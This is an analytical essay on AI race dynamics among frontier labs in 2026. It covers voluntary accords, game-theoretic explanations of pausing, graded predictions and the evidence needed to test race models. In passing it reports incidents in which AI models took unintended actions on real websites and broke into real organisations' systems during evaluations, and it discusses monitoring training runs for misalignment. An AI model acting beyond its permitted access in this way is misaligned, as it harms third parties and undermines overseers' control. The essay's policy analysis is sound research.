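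The July signatories had asked for government help with coordination, but the accord provides little of it. Auditors report to the company's board, so rivals don't learn whether the company is keeping its word. The government's reviews don't give rivals that information either. Earlier in September, advocates asked the White House in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the confidential framework it was using to review advanced models.

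### What the signatories did next

Companies tightened their controls over the following two months. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026). By November, Amodei writes, it had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, October 2026). It made this change after testers from METR and Redwood Research found that such runs went unmonitored.

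Both changes fit the accord's first layer, but the accord may not have caused them. Anthropic was responding to its own incidents, and METR's work at OpenAI covered the monitoring system as it was in July. More than two weeks before the signing, Anthropic had also promised to admit evaluators.

Companies kept releasing models. Google released most of its run of four after the accord, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Musk had called for a slowdown in September. The day after Anthropic's launch, he conceded that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...*, November 2026).

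These releases don't prove that nobody slowed down. Companies had probably begun work on most of the autumn's models before Amodei's essay, so a decision in September to slow down might not show in releases until 2027. We also can't see how fast each company could have gone. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the company's plans.

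In his November essay Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had voluntarily taken what he called first steps towards following these principles. If any of those steps has slowed Anthropic's progress, it would be a clear exception to the prediction that nobody slows down alone. Yet Amodei called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

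On 4 December, Kaplan wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs to recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders typically estimate. A rule that capped the size of training runs could therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to slow. Gan's proposed limit might do better because it covers all the computing power a lab uses for research, and Kaplan thinks this may still be the most important resource.

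The United States and China took one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House announced after a state visit in September. Amodei welcomes it in his November essay. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding about an accident, but it doesn't reveal how fast either side is developing AI.

### Four explanations of the September statements

Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. But if assurance is all they lack, they are in a stag hunt instead.

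On that reading, the events of September could be the start of a shift from a racing equilibrium to a restrained one. The Hugging Face attack could have raised the hazard that companies perceived enough for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model to sustain pacing, and a public exchange of promises could then have changed what the companies expected of one another. This explains why rivals agreed so quickly, but it does not easily explain why they then signed an accord without a limit on speed, or why releases continued so rapidly.

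A simpler explanation is that the statements were cheap talk, meaning that making them required no sacrifice and bound nobody. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI, and in the same year he founded xAI.

The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that cheap talk can fail even in a stag hunt. In the earlier payoff table, a developer that plans to race gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival races too. It therefore has the same reason to call for caution as a developer that plans to be careful, so its rival learns nothing from the call.

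Some of what happened, however, hurt the AI companies or put them at risk. Their share prices fell in the week after the essay. Anthropic gave outsiders access that could embarrass it. Altman's decision to delay the share sale also looks like a costly signal, though a weak one, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Sceptics see the proposal to slow the race as incumbents protecting themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its chief executive, made the proposal, and was preparing to sell shares after two profitable quarters. A leader may like a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But this doesn't explain why Musk, whose models were behind, agreed. He might have hoped that a limit at the frontier would give xAI time to catch up, in which case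 the limit would hurt Anthropic most. By September Anthropic also appeared close to meeting both of the conditions its own policy sets for a delay, since it was arguably in the lead and Amodei was warning of catastrophe.

Public alarm is the remaining explanation. In the week before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, had echoed him. Martin adds the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic report on attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons research. A company worried about its reputation would choose measures that the public can see and that don't slow its products, such as audits and board committees, and the accord consists of just these. This explanation fits September best, but it can't account for the July statement, which more than a thousand employees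 signed weeks before Coxon's warning.

These explanations could all be true at once. Amodei could sincerely want to slow down, Altman could be responding to alarm, and Musk could be trying to gain time. A model with identical players can't represent this mix of motives.

### Pausing alone or on condition

If every company fears slowing down alone, each could promise to pause provided the others do. Suppose there are two companies, an outside body can verify what they do, and the promises bind only if both make them. With the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both promise. If either refuses, both race and get 2, the same as without any promises. A company can therefore gain from promising and can't lose, so a refusal would suggest that it expects to win, doubts the verification or doesn't want a pause.

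Deciding who must take part is harder. A developer gives up nothing by making a promise that applies only if every developer in the world joins, because one absentee cancels it. A promise among a few American companies is more likely to take effect, but each would worry about Chinese developers. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and he argues that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. Whether he is right depends on how large the lead is and whether export controls preserve it.

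Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and saw coordination as the only way out. The case for stopping alone depends on how rivals would respond, and the race models differ in their predictions about that. A company that paused alone would also lose revenue and influence over the others, which is why Amodei wants to lead.

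Anthropic has so far taken a middle course between the two. It has adopted on its own the part of the plan that makes promises checkable, but it won't limit its speed until others agree to do the same. This makes sense if the companies keep racing because they distrust each other, since a conditional promise is worth little until somebody can verify it. If they are racing because each would rather win than have everyone be careful, evaluators will get a closer view of the race but won't slow it.

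### Grading the predictions

| Prediction | Grade by December 2026 | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition shortens safety testing | Supported | OpenAI's testers had days in 2025 where they had once had months |
| A developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival has | Undecided | OpenAI's and Google's policies allow for it, but a policy isn't conduct |
| Developers release every model as soon as it works | Contradicted | OpenAI delayed one model and Anthropic restricted another |
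| No developer slows its capability research alone | Supported so far | Leaders said they needed coordination, and releases continued |
| Greater perceived danger leads to restraint | Undecided | Statements and monitoring changed, but two months is too short to judge speed |

The first grade depends mostly on one company and unnamed sources, and the fourth could change if Anthropic's voluntary steps turn out to have slowed its research. Only some of the models behind these predictions came before the events. Armstrong and colleagues published theirs in 2013, but Gan wrote after the accord and already knew its terms.

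The companies' leaders also know this theory. The phrase "race to the bottom" appears in OpenAI's framework and in Amodei's first essay, and the July signatories described their own situation much as a modeller would. Jervis's objection about deterrence applies here too. If people use a theory's terms because they have learned the theory, their words are poor evidence that it explains their behaviour. How they use their computing power would be better evidence, but the companies publish very little about that.

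## What evidence would test AI race models?

An AI company might cut its testing time for at least three reasons. It may be in a rational race, in which its leaders judge their rivals sensibly and the company acts on one set of goals. It may be in a misperceived race, in which its leaders cling to a mistaken belief about a rival. Or it may be rushing because of internal politics, for instance because some managers would lose their budgets if it slowed down. All three can produce the same release dates, so a test needs an event that the company would respond to differently in each case.

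### Events that could separate the explanations

| Event | Rational race | Misperceived race | Internal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival proves weaker than believed | Leaders lower their estimate of the rival, and the lab takes more care | Leaders explain the news away, and the lab carries on | Leaders lower their estimate, but the lab carries on |
| A new rival enters | Less care, in most models | Less care if leaders already fear the newcomer, however weak it is | Less care if the newcomer helps those who want speed to win the argument |
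| Internal capabilities become public | Less care if the race turns out closer than expected, more if it turns out less close | A strong response to news that fits leaders' beliefs, and a weak one to news that doesn't | Better results on whatever outsiders can now see |
| A catastrophe looks likelier | Slower development if restraint would lower the risk, no change if rivals would run the same risk anyway | Least concern among the leaders who most want to win | Visible steps such as audits, with little change in speed |

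News that a rival is weak best distinguishes the three explanations because it removes a reason to hurry. A new rival gives everyone a reason or an excuse to speed up, so less care would fit all three. A higher risk of catastrophe is not a much better test, because some race models predict restraint in response and others predict no change.

The predicted response to a weak rival can also be large. In the 2013 model with public capabilities and full enmity, a leading lab that thinks it is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and should raise it to 0.6 on learning that its lead is really 0.6. If the lab doesn't become more careful, a researcher needs to find out what the people running it now believe. If they still think the rival is strong, they are misperceiving it. If they accept the news but the lab still doesn't take more care, internal politics becomes the more likely explanation.

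In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a firm races at low hazards whatever its rival does. A lab may also have good reasons to hurry that are unrelated to its rival, as the United States did when it finished the atomic bomb during the war with Japan. A modeller therefore has to say in advance which model applies and what else the lab wants.

AI companies have recently provided a partial example of capabilities becoming public. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Each company has therefore learned something about the other's progress, but not how much skill the later training adds. Both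 also chose when to publish, so whatever led them to publish might also have caused any change in their behaviour.

### What researchers would have to measure

Computing power is the easiest part of safety effort to count. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In Gan's model, racing labs devote about 9% of their research computing to safety. Anthropic's share was lower, but it covers only one week, and Anthropic may define safety work differently from Gan.

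Labs could abuse any such definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let a lab relabel capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want labs to log every computing job, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks, and describe a random sample of the projects they counted as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think extra precautions could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, an auditor could catch a large hidden research programme but might not notice if a safety programme the size of Anthropic's disappeared. Staff numbers would be a useful check, though job titles are a poor guide because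 some researchers work on both safety and capabilities.

To measure testing time, a researcher needs both the date training ended and the release date. System cards, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests, usually leave out the date training ended. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, doesn't require companies to publish it either. The law does require large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that each lab publish how long it spends building and how long it spends checking, which it could do on its own without revealing what its models can do.

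Minimum standards can make the effect of competition harder to see. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. But if every lab allows exactly 20 days, testing time will no longer vary with competition, and researchers will have to look for its effect in how much evaluators finish.

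Companies seldom publish records of the safeguards they have waived. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries and the companies' incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to a bill digest from Plural Policy. Even state legislators and the governor may receive incident reports with trade secrets removed, CalMatters (2025) reports. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Without company names, readers could not tell whether labs with close rivals had more incidents.

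New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's SB 53, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. More evidence would be available if the states let approved researchers use the named records under confidentiality rules, as some governments do with tax data.

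Leaders' private forecasts of their rivals are the hardest evidence to get, though some have come out in court. In a 2015 email that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public, Sam Altman told Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is direct evidence of what Altman said about a rival before OpenAI existed, but lawyers choose documents that help their side.

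Companies can be penalized for false statements in their filings, which makes filings more reliable than blog posts. PitchBook (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares, and Anthropic's public filing followed in October. But companies needn't tell investors in these filings how long they tested a model or what they privately thought of a competitor.

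Outside evaluators can see evidence that isn't public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought this was largely because AI was helping with the work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, and a company has more reason to withhold such evidence as the race intensifies.

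Delaying publication could solve part of this problem. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a leading model version lost half its share of revenue on a large online marketplace within twelve weeks, and 96% within a year. A lab would therefore give away little by releasing a model's testing dates a year late. Research methods may need a longer delay, because the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses only about 40% to 50% of its value in a year.

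### The labs and accidents missing from the data

Even complete records would omit races that never began and disasters that somebody averted. A lab that misses a dangerous flaw may appear in the data as an accident, but a lab that finds the flaw and quietly abandons the model won't appear at all. The records would also omit companies that stay out of the race because they fear a catastrophe. The remaining labs may be unusually willing to take risks, so they could look reckless even if competition had no effect on them. Fearon found the same selection effect in lists of crises.

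Voluntary publication of safety data adds another bias. Suppose ten labs have a close rival and ten don't, and only labs that test for ten weeks publish their testing times. Every published time would then be ten weeks, so readers couldn't tell from those times whether rivalry shortens testing.

| | No close rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Labs that test for ten weeks | 5 | 2 |
| Labs that test for less | 5 (six weeks each) | 8 (five weeks each) |
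| True average | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Published average | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |

Competition cuts testing by two weeks on average, but the published figures show no difference. The number of labs that publish falls from five to two, so a researcher who also counted the labs that didn't publish would have a clue that the figures were misleading.

Mandatory reporting reduces this bias only for incidents the law covers. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident of 2026. The number of recorded incidents also depends on which labs search for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four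 cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. A lab that never searched would have no such cases on record and might look safer than Anthropic.

### How many releases would be enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether close competition cuts average testing time from 8 weeks to 6, when testing times have a standard deviation of 3 weeks. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of detecting an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing one that is. The number of releases needed in each group is then

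2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / (8 − 6)² ≈ 35.3,

or 36 after rounding up. The two groups together need 72 independent releases. The main sample in Zhang and colleagues has only 62 frontier versions from all developers over about two years, and another count in the same paper has 30, of which 8 were Anthropic's.

Releases from one lab are not independent, because the same managers and testing software influence all of them. If each lab contributes six releases to a group, and any two of those have a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs 1 + (5 × 0.5) = 3.5 times as many releases as they would if releases were independent. That is 126 releases from 21 labs in each group, and there are far fewer frontier labs than that.

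Comparing each lab's testing before and after a rival draws close controls for lasting differences between labs. But testing may also change for other reasons over the same period, such as the automation that OpenAI cited to explain its shorter tests. Large effects are easier to detect. Detecting a fall in testing time from 8 weeks to 4 would take only about ten independent releases per group.

Researchers can also get more cases by studying smaller developers. *Racing to Release* (2026) takes the framework that Hill and Stein tested on protein structures and applies it to the many models that developers adapt from a shared base model and release on Hugging Face. These developers compete mainly for visibility and recognition. Researchers could use such data to test whether competition lowers the quality of AI models, but not whether a company would risk a catastrophe to win.

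### What each kind of study could show

An event study compares a lab's behaviour just before and just after a rival's move. Zhang and colleagues tried this with market shares and found that an existing version's share fell by about 57% on average in the twelve weeks after a rival released a comparable model. But the share had already been falling by about 5% a week, and that trend alone would have produced a fall of about 45%. Comparable releases arrived more than once every two weeks, and the data set contained only three periods quiet enough for comparison. A study of testing times would have the same problem.

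An interruption that rivals didn't cause would be a better event to study, such as when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. If other labs then spent longer testing the models they were about to release, they may previously have been hurrying because of Anthropic. However, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's research presumably continued. Other labs might also have slowed down because they feared the government would force them to withdraw models too.

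An experimenter can create the event deliberately. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk of a setback, which is a controlled way of making a catastrophe look more likely. In a new experiment, researchers could tell half the players midway through that their rival is slower than they had thought, then ask them to estimate the rival's speed and watch their next moves. To learn anything about internal politics, the researchers would need teams as players.

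Researchers can also build the statistical model from the game itself, as Signorino and Tarar did with deterrence crises. Zhang and colleagues used their estimates of customer demand in a game where two developers decide each month whether to pay for a new release. If a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of annual revenue, each developer in the game releases four to six times a year, as the leading developers do. The timing fits less well, because developers in the game never release in the same month, whereas the market leader's median frontier release came a week after a rival's. If a release costs between 1% and 3% of revenue, the developers' best responses cycle without settling, so the game gives no prediction.

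This method is most useful for measuring what race models assume. By the same estimates, if one of three equal developers gains a lead equivalent to about three and a half months of frontier progress, its market share rises from 27% to 46%. Small leads therefore matter a great deal, at least among customers who switch easily. The 2013 model's warning about public information depends on small leads being decisive. But the game leaves out safety and assumes that developers are rational. To test the assumption of rationality, a researcher would have to compare the game with a version in which developers hold mistaken beliefs, and see which better predicts releases that weren't used to build either version.

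Modellers could publish dated predictions that name a measure, a direction and a deadline, and specify which equilibrium they expect. This would stop them from choosing a model after seeing what the labs did. For example, Gan predicts that each lab will race harder as more labs join, if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. But it takes about 47 independent yes-or-no predictions, at the same error rates, to distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss. Even a good record wouldn't show why the predictions came true, because office politics can also keep a lab moving fast.

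To find out why, researchers need documents. A historian could follow one lab through several release decisions, as Stein did with Egypt's decisions about war, including some made before a rival's setback and some made after. The best documents would be forecasts of the rival written before each decision, along with records of who decided, who objected and whether the objection changed anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to write decision records of this kind before they act. Researchers could use such files to learn whether leaders rejected the news about their rival, or accepted it and lost the argument inside the company. They couldn't learn from them how common either outcome is, and a lab that opened its files voluntarily would probably have expected to look good.
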